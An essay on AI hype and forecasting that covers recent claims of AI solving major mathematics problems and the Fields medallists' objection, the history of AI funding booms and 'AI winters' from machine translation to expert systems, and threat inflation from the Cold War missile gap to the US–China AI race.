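Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the mistake as the latest sign that the company's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". Yet in 2026 AI solved major open problems in many fields of mathematics. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which mathematicians consider among the hardest in their subject.

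Weil's claim was false when he made it, and the later successes don't change that. But a false claim about what one model has done is weak evidence about what its successors will do.

*NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025), which advises language-technology researchers on talking to journalists, concedes that one researcher's restraint is unlikely to change how the public sees the field. In June 2026 the mathematician Michael Harris complained that the media were uncritically repeating AI companies' publicity about mathematics. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) describes a worry, shared by optimists and pessimists, that such coverage gives people a distorted idea of what mathematics is for.

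### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration. One of them, Tao (2026), posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but they object to AI companies using such problems as benchmarks.

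They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of progress because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them. The real goal was understanding, and the solution was a proxy for it. If AI companies produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, mathematicians could have many more answers without understanding much more.

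The medallists also criticise rushed announcements that leave no time to give a proper explanation or cite earlier work. The Erdős episode was an earlier example of this risk, since the ten solutions were other people's work.

Publicity helps explain why companies choose these problems. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) describes companies racing to show what their models can do by solving the most prominent problems. Even an accurate announcement can therefore reflect this incentive, because a company has more reason to work on a problem that will make headlines than on one that would teach mathematicians more. Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, and later wrote about it with mixed feelings.

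More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, explained on his blog why he had not signed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the declaration's objections "will not age well". He argues that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a proof, have changed before, such as when mathematicians began using computers in proofs. He adds that it may take many people to interpret a proof by AI, but that this is also true of some human proofs. Nguyen works for one of the companies in the race, but his argument rests on the history of mathematics, which readers can check.

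## Funding booms and withdrawals in AI research, 1960s to 1990s

Several times between the 1950s and the 1990s, governments and companies funded AI research generously and then withdrew much of the money. Researchers call the worst of these withdrawals "AI winters". There is a lot of truth in the usual explanation that researchers promised too much and their funders lost patience, but funders often had other reasons to stop, and in one case they stopped after researchers had met the agreed target.

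### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, a computer at IBM's headquarters in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the demonstration, predicted that in "five, perhaps three years" machines might be translating texts in important fields. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), called the demonstration "an unqualified success" but also reported Dostert's caveat that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out.

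The Georgetown-IBM translation program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules, including one that reversed the order of two words. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains that the rules covered a narrow range of sentences about chemistry. Journalists preferred the sentences on other topics, for which the team had written special dictionary entries. Other translation researchers disliked the publicity, but Dostert wanted to attract funds and eventually did.

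Georgetown received its first government grant for machine translation, worth $100,000, in June 1956, apparently because of Soviet interest in the field. By 1963 the university had received about $1.7 million, much of it from the CIA. When the team tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output, and the whole process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

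By then the CIA, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation were all paying for such research, and their request for independent advice led to the creation of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, estimated that the government had spent about $20 million over ten years and found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". In one test, people reading uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

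ALPAC also found that the government had little need for machine translation. One official translation service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 in a typical month. Its work cost far less than the Air Force's machine-aided translations, and editors generally thought it was better. The committee wrote that it might have taken a different view if there had been a pressing need, which a more modest forecast in 1954 would not have created.

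Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, estimates that American spending on translation research was nearer $12 million to $13 million, because the standard total included computer equipment and loosely related linguistics. He also shows that, contrary to the standard story, the withdrawal began before the ALPAC report. Georgetown received no funding after 1963 and Harvard's project ended in 1964, though one at the University of Texas continued until 1975. The committee wanted the government to keep supporting computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and its chairman suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year.

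Still, the report badly damaged the field's reputation. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions had translation projects by then. One of ALPAC's most persuasive points was that the 1954 sentences read better than the output of newer systems. The comparison was unfair, since Dostert's team had chosen its sentences and the newer programs had to translate ordinary text. The 1954 demonstration was now hurting researchers who had disapproved of it.

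The later date Dostert gave was 1959. In 1977, Canada's weather service began using a program to translate its weather forecasts, a much narrower subject than the ones he had in mind.

### Forecasts of thinking machines

In November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers that machines could already think, learn and create. His lecture, joint work with the computer scientist Allen Newell, was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) and made four forecasts for the next ten years. Simon later predicted more broadly that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. People usually quote this prediction from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, but Grudin (2009), in *AI and HCI*, dates it to 1960.

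| Forecast | Due | What happened | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 | +30 years |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, which people had posed in the 1930s, in 1996 | About +29 years |
| A computer will write music that critics value | 1967 | Programs have written music, but critics disagree about its worth | Too vague to score |
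| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | 1967 | Not yet | At least +59 years |
| Machines will be able to do any work a person can do | 1980 or 1985 | Not yet | At least +41 years |

Few people knew more about the subject than Simon and Newell, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) remarks on how extreme their expectations were given that knowledge. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, psychologists heavily criticized the speech at the time, as did mathematicians, including Richard Bellman.

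In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted an even bolder forecast from Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at MIT, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Histories of AI often repeat the line, but it is less reliable as evidence because Minsky said he had been misquoted.

It is hard to show that forecasts like these won much money. The most important American funder was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), whose computing office opened in 1962 under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He had read an Air Force estimate that intelligent machines were about twenty years away. In the meantime, which he wrote "may be 10 or 500" years, he expected people and computers to work closely together. He then funded AI generously. Grudin reports that MIT's Project MAC, which worked on AI and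 on sharing computers between users, received $14 million for 1963, in 2009 dollars. Licklider paid for this research because he thought it would be useful whether or not the optimists' dates were right.

### The perceptron

The Navy promised more than Simon did. In July 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the Navy had revealed the embryo of a computer that it expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. The machine was the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The Navy expected a version that could read and write to be ready in about a year, at a cost of $100,000. Rosenblatt's team did build a perceptron that learned to recognise simple shapes and letters.

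A basic perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after mistakes. Suppose it has two inputs, with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t*, and should switch on when exactly one input is on. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be below zero. It must switch on for either input alone, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, so the perceptron wrongly switches on when both inputs are on, however much it is trained.

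Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved much more general limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Networks with extra layers can solve the two-input problem, but nobody then had a good way to train them, and Minsky and Papert guessed that extending the research to them would be fruitless. Minsky and Papert belonged to a rival school, which wrote programs that manipulated symbols by rules, and both schools competed for the same military money.

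The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, found that neural network research was already in decline when the book appeared, although the book is usually blamed for ending it. He argued that the symbolic school helped turn theorems about simple networks into a verdict on the whole approach. No single official decided to stop funding it. The Navy's promise was absurd for 1958, but the funders who lost interest were abandoning the approach that eventually worked. In 1986 backpropagation became widely known as a way to train networks with several layers, and today's leading AI models are neural networks.

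### The Lighthill report

Britain made its decision more formally. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded academic research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI, and it published his report the next year. He approved of automation for specific tasks and of computer models of the brain. He criticized the work meant to connect the two, especially general-purpose robots, and concluded that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised".

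James Lighthill's main technical objection was that methods that worked on toy problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities grew too quickly. A program with ten choices at each step faces 100,000 possible sequences after five steps and 100 billion billion after twenty. He was also unimpressed that respected scientists still told him to expect an all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s.

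A robot at the University of Edinburgh could pick parts out of a jumbled heap and assemble a toy car. But the council cut its support, and Grudin writes that British funding "all but vanished".

Lighthill's complaint about promises was sincere, but it may not have decided the outcome. The historian Jon Agar has shown that the council steered the supposedly independent review from the start. He also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Robots built to explore intelligence in general would have done badly by that standard regardless of what researchers had promised.

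### The speech programme that met its target

In 1971 ARPA began a five-year programme, costing about $3 million a year, to build computers that understood speech. A committee led by Newell had set unusually exact goals for 1976. A system should accept continuous speech from several cooperative speakers in a quiet room, handle a 1,000-word vocabulary, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences.

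Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy did this. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misunderstood about 5% of sentences. Its designers had combined every sentence its grammar allowed into one large network of sounds. To recognise a sentence, the program looked for the path through the network that best matched the recording, dropping unpromising paths along the way.

The method depended on a very restrictive grammar, so speakers had to phrase their requests in ways the designers had anticipated. Harpy was also far too slow for conversation on the computers of the time. The goals permitted both limitations, but an officer who wanted to talk to a computer would have found Harpy of little use. DARPA did not fund the follow-on programme the researchers wanted.

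People at DARPA may not have agreed on why the agency cut speech research. At an AI conference in 1984, an audience member asked Ron Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA, about the speech programme's perceived failure. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), a transcript of the discussion, records his answer. Ohlander had not been at DARPA when the cut was made, but from talking to people who had, he thought managers had "sacrificed" speech research to make room for newer projects. He added that most of the AI programme had survived.

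### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that reasoned by logic and could eventually converse and translate. The project produced fast parallel computers and software for them, but few companies wanted either, because ordinary computers were improving quickly. It ended roughly on schedule. In June 1992 *The New York Times* reported that Japan had spent more than $400 million and was offering to give the software away.

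The project's largest effect may have been abroad, where governments treated Japan's plans as a threat. Britain, which had cut AI funding a decade earlier, started its own programme. In the United States, DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and planned to spend $600 million in the first five years. To win support, it promised the armed services a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. These promises then became the researchers' tasks, as in the promise–requirement cycle.

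The vehicle followed roads in early tests, mostly at low speed. DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s, before it produced anything an army could use. Grudin estimates that DARPA had spent $2 billion in 2009 dollars by then without getting any of the three systems. Self-driving vehicles first finished DARPA's desert race in 2005.

The decision to cut AI spending owed a lot to the appointment of Jack Schwartz as head of the computing office in 1987. Schwartz, a mathematician, doubted that AI was the most promising use of the money, and he cut the office's spending on it sharply. At the 1984 conference, Ohlander had put the chances of another withdrawal like the one from speech research at "nil", partly because the agency's director, Robert Cooper, was so enthusiastic, but Cooper left the following year.

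Strategic Computing research did contribute to a useful tool, the scheduling program DART, which the American military used to plan transport during the Gulf War of 1990–91. DARPA later said that the savings had repaid its previous thirty years of spending on AI, though it had an obvious interest in making that claim. DART was not one of the three systems that the agency had promised.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

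Private companies paid for much of the 1980s boom by buying expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if–then rules taken from a specialist's knowledge. The best-known example, R1, chose the parts needed to complete customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment. Its success encouraged other companies to expect similar results. Grudin cites an estimate that 150 American companies invested $2 billion in AI in 1985.

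Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. By the late 1980s, cheaper general-purpose computers ran Lisp nearly as well, and the companies that made Lisp machines collapsed. This was mainly a failure to foresee the price of hardware, because an expert system could be as valuable as its supporters claimed without needing a Lisp machine.

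Expert systems also disappointed many buyers. They were costly to keep up to date and failed on cases their rules did not cover. Attendance at the main American AI conference peaked at 4,000 to 5,000 between 1986 and 1988 and fell below 2,000 in 1991. *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) compares the unrealistic expectations of the time to those of the dot-com boom. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1994 article, the term "artificial intelligence" had once "worked magic with venture capitalists" and then "became poison", so companies began to hide the AI in their products.

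Wilson summarises the computer scientist James Hendler's argument that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems just as industry was finding uses for them. Disowning them made AI's record look worse than it was, because if people stop counting a technique as AI once it works, only the failures are left in the record.

### Did broken promises cause the withdrawals?

Overpromising does not seem to have been the main cause of the funding withdrawals. Harpy's team met its target and lost the programme anyway. Fields that had never promised thinking machines also went through reversals. At the 1984 conference, a mathematician in the audience recalled that his own subject had gone from a shortage of PhDs in the early 1960s to a glut by the end of the decade, and that the aerospace industry had been through something similar.

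One cause of the cuts, the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, affected many fields besides AI. It barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a military function. Congress soon weakened the rule, but DARPA's managers kept asking for military results during the 1970s. Open-ended AI research was vulnerable because one agency funded so much of it. The amendment does not explain the cuts in Britain or those in machine translation, which had already lost most of its funding.

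Hendler gives less weight to promises than the standard account does. He traces the AI winter of the late 1980s partly to American cuts in the 1970s, whose effects took five to ten years to appear because existing projects ran their course. He also blames the disowning of successful work and the arrival of cheap computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Grudin quotes, thought the workstations of the 1980s were too weak for serious AI. If he was right, researchers who promised less would also have failed, though they would have disappointed fewer people.

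Overpromising probably mattered most because it set the standard by which projects were judged. A new official who found a half-working vehicle could cancel it more easily because DARPA had promised a finished one. Promises may also have made the work worse by attracting money faster than the field could use it. Roger Schank, a Yale researcher, told the 1984 panel that someone from ARPA had complained to him of having more money than scientists to spend it on. He also said companies were filling their AI groups with people who had read one book on the subject.

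Even so, the booms may have left the field better off. If researchers had forecast that thinking machines would take fifty years, DARPA might never have offered them a billion dollars, and some of that money trained people who continued AI research after funding fell. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed with smaller promises and steadier funding.

### Why warnings had little effect

Some researchers saw the danger early. In 1976 Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, attacked his colleagues' habits in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. One habit was naming a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then believing it understood something. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still impressed. He also wanted researchers to document their failures so that others could learn from them.

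Drew McDermott chaired a 1984 panel called "The Dark Ages of AI", where he described a worst case for the next five years. The US Strategic Computing program would collapse because its autonomous vehicles didn't work, Japan's Fifth Generation project would come to nothing, every AI start-up would fail and nobody could get money for AI. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter". He thought it unlikely, but much of it happened, some of it within the five years.

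The other speakers disagreed about the risk. Schank feared that disappointed company presidents would complain to senior officials at the Defense Department. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built R1, doubted that disappointment would lead funders to withdraw. He found that customers were usually cautious, and that he was often the one proposing a bigger role for the software. He argued that people who expected too much would become better informed and carry on.

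Schank also described his own part in the problem. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years. He now admitted that he hadn't. The commercial boom worried him, yet he had joined it: "I got scared and started a company at the same time."

His behaviour made sense, because the person who makes a promise gets most of the benefit, while the whole field shares the later loss of trust. Suppose fifty equal laboratories share $100 million a year, so each gets $2 million. A laboratory that exaggerates wins an extra $300,000 from its rivals, but the eventual disappointment costs the field $1 million. The laboratory's share of that loss is $20,000, so it still gains $280,000. If all fifty exaggerate, their gains cancel out and the field loses $50 million, which cuts each laboratory's funding from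 $2 million to $1 million. Even then, a laboratory that held back alone would have been worse off, because it would have given up $300,000 to save $20,000.

The figures are invented, but they show why everybody can believe a warning and still not act on it. Real researchers had even less reason for restraint, because they were rewarded years before the losses came, and much of the loss fell on students who had promised nothing. A funder could have helped by penalizing only the laboratories that missed their targets. Instead, when DARPA cut speech research, Carnegie Mellon lost funding along with groups whose systems had performed worse.

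The incentive would be weaker in a more concentrated field. A laboratory that received half of the money would bear $500,000 of the $1 million loss and would do better to be honest.

### Customers and investors instead of agencies

AI no longer depends on a few officials, because customers and private investors provide most of the money. No single person could now damage the field as badly as a sceptical mathematician at DARPA could in 1987. Customers also check promises faster than the agencies did. A company that pays for an AI model every month can stop when the model isn't useful, and the rapid growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue suggests that many customers find the models useful. ALPAC's most damaging finding was that the government didn't need machine translation, and that would be hard to say of current AI models.

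The closest historical parallel to today's AI boom is therefore the expert systems boom, which private money also drove. It shows that a technology with real customers can still collapse if people have invested expecting many more. Investors today are paying for data centres that only much higher revenue would justify. They could lose a lot of money even if AI keeps improving, just as buyers of Lisp machines lost money on the hardware although Lisp still worked. An AI winter of that kind would reduce investment and slow progress, but existing products would probably keep selling.

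Today's field is also more concentrated than the one Schank worked in. A frontier developer with a large share of the market would suffer much of the harm from any loss of confidence in AI, so it has more reason to be careful than one laboratory among fifty. A small start-up that calls itself an AI company has almost no such incentive.

The old forecasts show that leading experts can predict advances thirty years too early. They are weaker evidence of how wrong today's experts are, because Simon and Dostert were extrapolating from tiny demonstrations, while forecasters now have years of results from large systems in everyday use. ALPAC's chairman warned in 1966 that small-scale experiments with language had "proved seriously deceptive". Past pessimists were often right about the next ten years but wrong to treat a failed method as a dead end. Machine translation, speech recognition, neural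 networks and self-driving cars all eventually worked, decades later than their first supporters had predicted.

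## Threat inflation, from the missile gap to the US–China AI race

Governments often pay for a technology because they fear that a rival will get it first, as American officials did in 1983 after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project. They depend on forecasts of what the rival will build, and the forecasters can gain as much from exaggerating a foreign programme as founders do from exaggerating their own. Threat inflation means presenting an adversary as stronger, or closer to a capability, than the evidence supports.

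### Why officials overestimate an adversary

A missile forecast is harder to check than a start-up's revenue forecast, because the adversary hides its weapons and the forecaster's own government usually keeps the estimate secret. Analysts also expect more blame for missing a real threat than for warning of an imaginary one. The armed services often supply the estimates and then ask for money to meet the threat. The government may already have paid for its response by the time anyone can show that the enemy's weapons don't exist.

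The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* adds that the benefits of an ambitious foreign policy are concentrated while its costs are spread out. A new missile may be worth billions to the company that builds it but cost each taxpayer a few dollars a year, so the company follows the debate closely and most taxpayers don't. *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), edited by Thrall and Cramer, compares this kind of explanation, based on domestic politics, with three others. Realists think states in a dangerous world sensibly prepare for the worst. Psychologists point to errors in how people judge danger, and constructivists point to shared ideas about who counts as an enemy.

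A high estimate of a threat is not proof of inflation, since some caution is sensible when evidence is thin. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, lists four signs that claims go beyond ordinary caution. The claims may be more extreme than disinterested experts would find plausible, or they may assume the worst on many unrelated questions at once. Officials may accept alarming evidence more readily than reassuring evidence. The argument may also be circular. Before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, for example, officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence of his weapons and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

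Kaufmann attributes the success of those claims partly to the president's authority and control of intelligence, and partly to the shock of the September 11 attacks. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) disputes that either presidential power or public fear explains their success. The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 is a better case for measuring threat inflation, because rival agencies recorded estimates for each year and we now know the true numbers.

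### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

The missile gap scare began with American estimates of Soviet bomber numbers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers flying past, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* suggests that the same ten aircraft flew past more than once, though nobody has confirmed this. By 1956, the United States officially estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such bombers within four or five years.

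In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history of the missile gap, Bird and Bird reprint a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan on how CIA economists checked the Air Force's estimate of Soviet Bison bomber production. The Air Force had assumed that the Moscow factory built the planes in batches of ten. The economists looked at photographs of tail numbers and found some ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the batches contained five planes, so the factory was building about half as many as the Air Force thought.

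The figure of 500 had another source, which the tail numbers didn't affect. American analysts had calculated that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to hit all its presumed targets, and they expected it to build that many. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on the same type of rocket. The large bomber forecasts then disappeared. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number.

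*The Soviet ICBM Program*, a CIA special estimate from December 1957, forecast that the Soviet Union would have ten missiles sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 one year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. At this stage, the Army, Navy and Air Force all agreed.

A month earlier, a panel of outside experts had given President Eisenhower a secret report on defence. The Security Resources Panel's *Report to the President* (1957), usually called the Gaither report after the panel's first director, warned of a threat that "may become critical in 1959 or early 1960". The panel feared that Soviet missiles would destroy American bombers on the ground. It wanted to raise the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600, and its whole programme would have cost about $44 billion over five years.

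Newspaper readers saw even larger numbers. In July 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop published figures that he attributed to American intelligence. In these figures, the Soviet Union had 100 ICBMs in 1959 and 2,000 in 1963, while the United States had none in 1959 and 130 in 1963. Phillips (1959) repeated them in *The Growing Missile Gap* and commented that there was "every reason to believe" the Russians would reach them. Phillips was a retired brigadier general, so his readers had some reason to trust him.

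### Forecasts and actual numbers

By 1960 the agencies no longer agreed. The table compares Alsop's figures with the declassified estimates and with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had. Alsop counted all missiles, while the agencies counted only missiles on launchers, the ones that matter in a surprise attack.

| Forecaster and date | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
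| Alsop, July 1958 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Joint estimate, February 1960 | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force, August 1960 | 35 | 200 | | 700 |
| CIA, August 1960 | | 150 | | 400 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | A few | 50 | | 200 |
| Air Force, June 1961 | | At least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| Army and Navy, June 1961 | | A few | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | | 50 | 100 | 250 |
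| Joint estimate, September 1961 | | 10–25 | | 75–125 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

The August 1960 figures come from the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Bird and Bird give most of the other figures, including the actual numbers, which CIA analysts worked out later.

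Secrecy kept the lower estimates from many of the people who used the forecasts. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, stopped receiving the joint estimates after 1958 and relied on the Air Force's own. RAND's strategists tested their conclusions by assuming an attack with only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, and thought these lower numbers were optimistic. Almost none of them knew that other agencies expected 50.

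Some of the most alarming claims came from people with a direct stake. Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force colonel, worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas missile. In August 1958 he and Senator Stuart Symington, a likely presidential candidate, told Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, that his staff were hiding Soviet missile tests. The CIA had counted only six ICBM tests. Investigators found no others and suspected that Lanphier's sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles.

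Lanphier did notice a real contradiction, though. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests to be reliable, so a country that had carried out six could not soon have hundreds ready. He concluded that the CIA had missed some tests. Over the following months, Dulles and his staff came to accept that the forecast was wrong instead.

Lowering the forecast made officials look dishonest. In January 1960 Senator Lyndon Johnson asked Dulles why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". The defence secretary had just said that the estimates were now based on what the Soviet Union intended to build, rather than on what it could build. To critics this sounded like an excuse for spending less. Johnson, Symington and John F. Kennedy were all seeking the Democratic nomination that year.

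Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his campaign and won the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points. In an election that close, almost any issue might have decided the result, so nobody can show that this one did. Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the gap, partly because of photographs from the U-2 spy plane, but he kept that evidence secret.

### What the satellites found

The U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Analysts could find no launch site outside the test range, but they couldn't rule one out. The flights over Soviet territory ended after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

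In August 1960, a Corona satellite dropped its first film of the Soviet Union back to earth. That mission photographed more of the country than all 24 U-2 flights had. In 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing and had very few ICBMs.

A partial search can refute a large forecast. Suppose 200 launchers are spread over 25 sites, with eight at each, and satellites have photographed half of the places where a site could be. If each site is equally likely to be in either half, the chance that the photographs miss all 25 is one in 2²⁵, or about one in 34 million. If there were only one site, they would miss it half the time. Partial coverage could therefore rule out the Air Force's forecast long before it could rule out a small hidden force.

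This reasoning assumes that people looking at a photograph would recognise a missile site. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's bomber force, argued that they wouldn't, because the missiles were hidden in barns and medieval monasteries. Anyone who accepts that argument can treat a photograph showing no missiles as evidence that they are well hidden, so a search that finds nothing won't change their mind.

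By September 1961 American intelligence had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to contain Soviet long-range missiles. That month's joint estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), made "a sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. Alsop, who had done much to publicise the missile gap, reported the new estimate four days later. America was in fact ahead, and according to Bird and Bird it probably had been since 1959.

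### The services' budgets as a test

The disagreement of August 1960 is close to an experiment on incentive bias, because the agencies shared most of their evidence but had different things to gain. A large Soviet missile force would justify more American bombers and missiles, which belonged mainly to the Air Force. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so a small Soviet force suited them better, while the CIA had no missiles to buy.

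Their forecasts for mid-1963 differed in the way these interests would lead us to expect. The Air Force's was 609 launchers too high, the CIA's 309 and the Army and Navy's 109. If an agency without a weapons budget would have overestimated by roughly as much as the CIA did, about half of the Air Force's error was specific to the Air Force. But the CIA wasn't entirely neutral, because it had relied on Air Force analysis for years and had endorsed the earlier, higher estimates.

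The Air Force also revised its estimates less than the other agencies did as the evidence improved. In September 1961, when the others settled on 10 to 25 launchers, the Air Force's intelligence chief still believed there had been about 50 in the middle of the year. He had cut his forecast for mid-1963 from 550 to 250, but this was still nearly three times the actual number.

The services differed in more than their financial interests, though. In August 1960 the State Department's intelligence chief, who like the CIA had no missiles to buy, expected more Soviet launchers than the CIA did. In its dissents, the Air Force argued that Soviet leaders wanted outright military superiority, not just the ability to deter an attack. An officer who had spent his career planning to destroy an enemy's forces from the air could sincerely expect the enemy to plan the same. If the Air Force promoted people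 who thought this way, its estimates would be high even if no one adjusted a number to please a budget office.

The Navy's low missile estimates were closer to the truth, but partly because its intelligence chief underestimated Soviet engineers in general. He had worked on nuclear materials during the war and for years refused to believe that the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb.

The Army and Navy's estimate was the most accurate of the three, but few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took it seriously, partly because the Army and Navy obviously stood to gain from it. People who discounted it because of that motive ended up further from the truth, when they could have asked what evidence it rested on. The Army's intelligence chief had given a good answer in a footnote. He argued that much of the evidence consisted of "negative indications", such as the absence of any launch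 sites, and that his colleagues were wrong to reject it as insufficient.

### Honest reasons to expect more missiles

Soviet leaders wanted Americans to believe in the missile gap. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and that June two CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact. A government that ignores an enemy's public boasts about nuclear missiles takes a serious risk.

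The forecasters also assumed, reasonably but wrongly, that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile it was testing, known in the West as the SS-6, in large numbers. But the missile was huge, and crews couldn't leave it fuelled for long. Soviet leaders built only a handful of launchers for it and waited for a better design, a decision the forecasters couldn't have discovered by counting factories.

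The Soviet threat to Europe was real. In the September 1961 estimate, analysts confirmed 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of America's allies, and acknowledged that Soviet planners apparently wanted more of these than previously thought.

American intelligence had also underestimated the Soviet Union. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one that August, so the signed error was about −4 years. Analysts who remembered this, or Pearl Harbor, had reason to fear another surprise.

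The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, whose work at RAND had helped raise fears of a surprise attack, compared the forecasts that American defence secretaries published in the 1960s with later counts of Soviet missiles and bombers. He found that most of the forecasts had been too low, and published the comparison in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). The finding suited Wohlstetter, who favoured a strong nuclear force, but others could check it. The Soviet Union had 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963, and the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* counted 1,527 in October 1972.

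Threat assessments therefore don't always err in the same direction. After 1961, the defence secretary wanted to limit the number of American missiles, so a high forecast was less useful to him, and analysts had just been embarrassed by one. Either could explain the change, as could an honest belief that the Soviet Union would stop building missiles once it could deter an attack.

The missile gap forecasts were about 1960 to 1963, so the later Soviet build-up doesn't vindicate them. The scare may even have been partly responsible for that build-up. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that it helped to set patterns that lasted throughout the arms race. The United States had about 1,000 ICBMs by the late 1960s, and Soviet leaders had good reason to want to catch up, though they might have built just as many missiles without the scare.

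### Claims that China is overtaking the United States

Many Americans now describe artificial intelligence as a race with China. In 2021 the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, warned that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. It recommended raising federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and its other members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. They knew the technology well, and their companies stood to gain from the spending.

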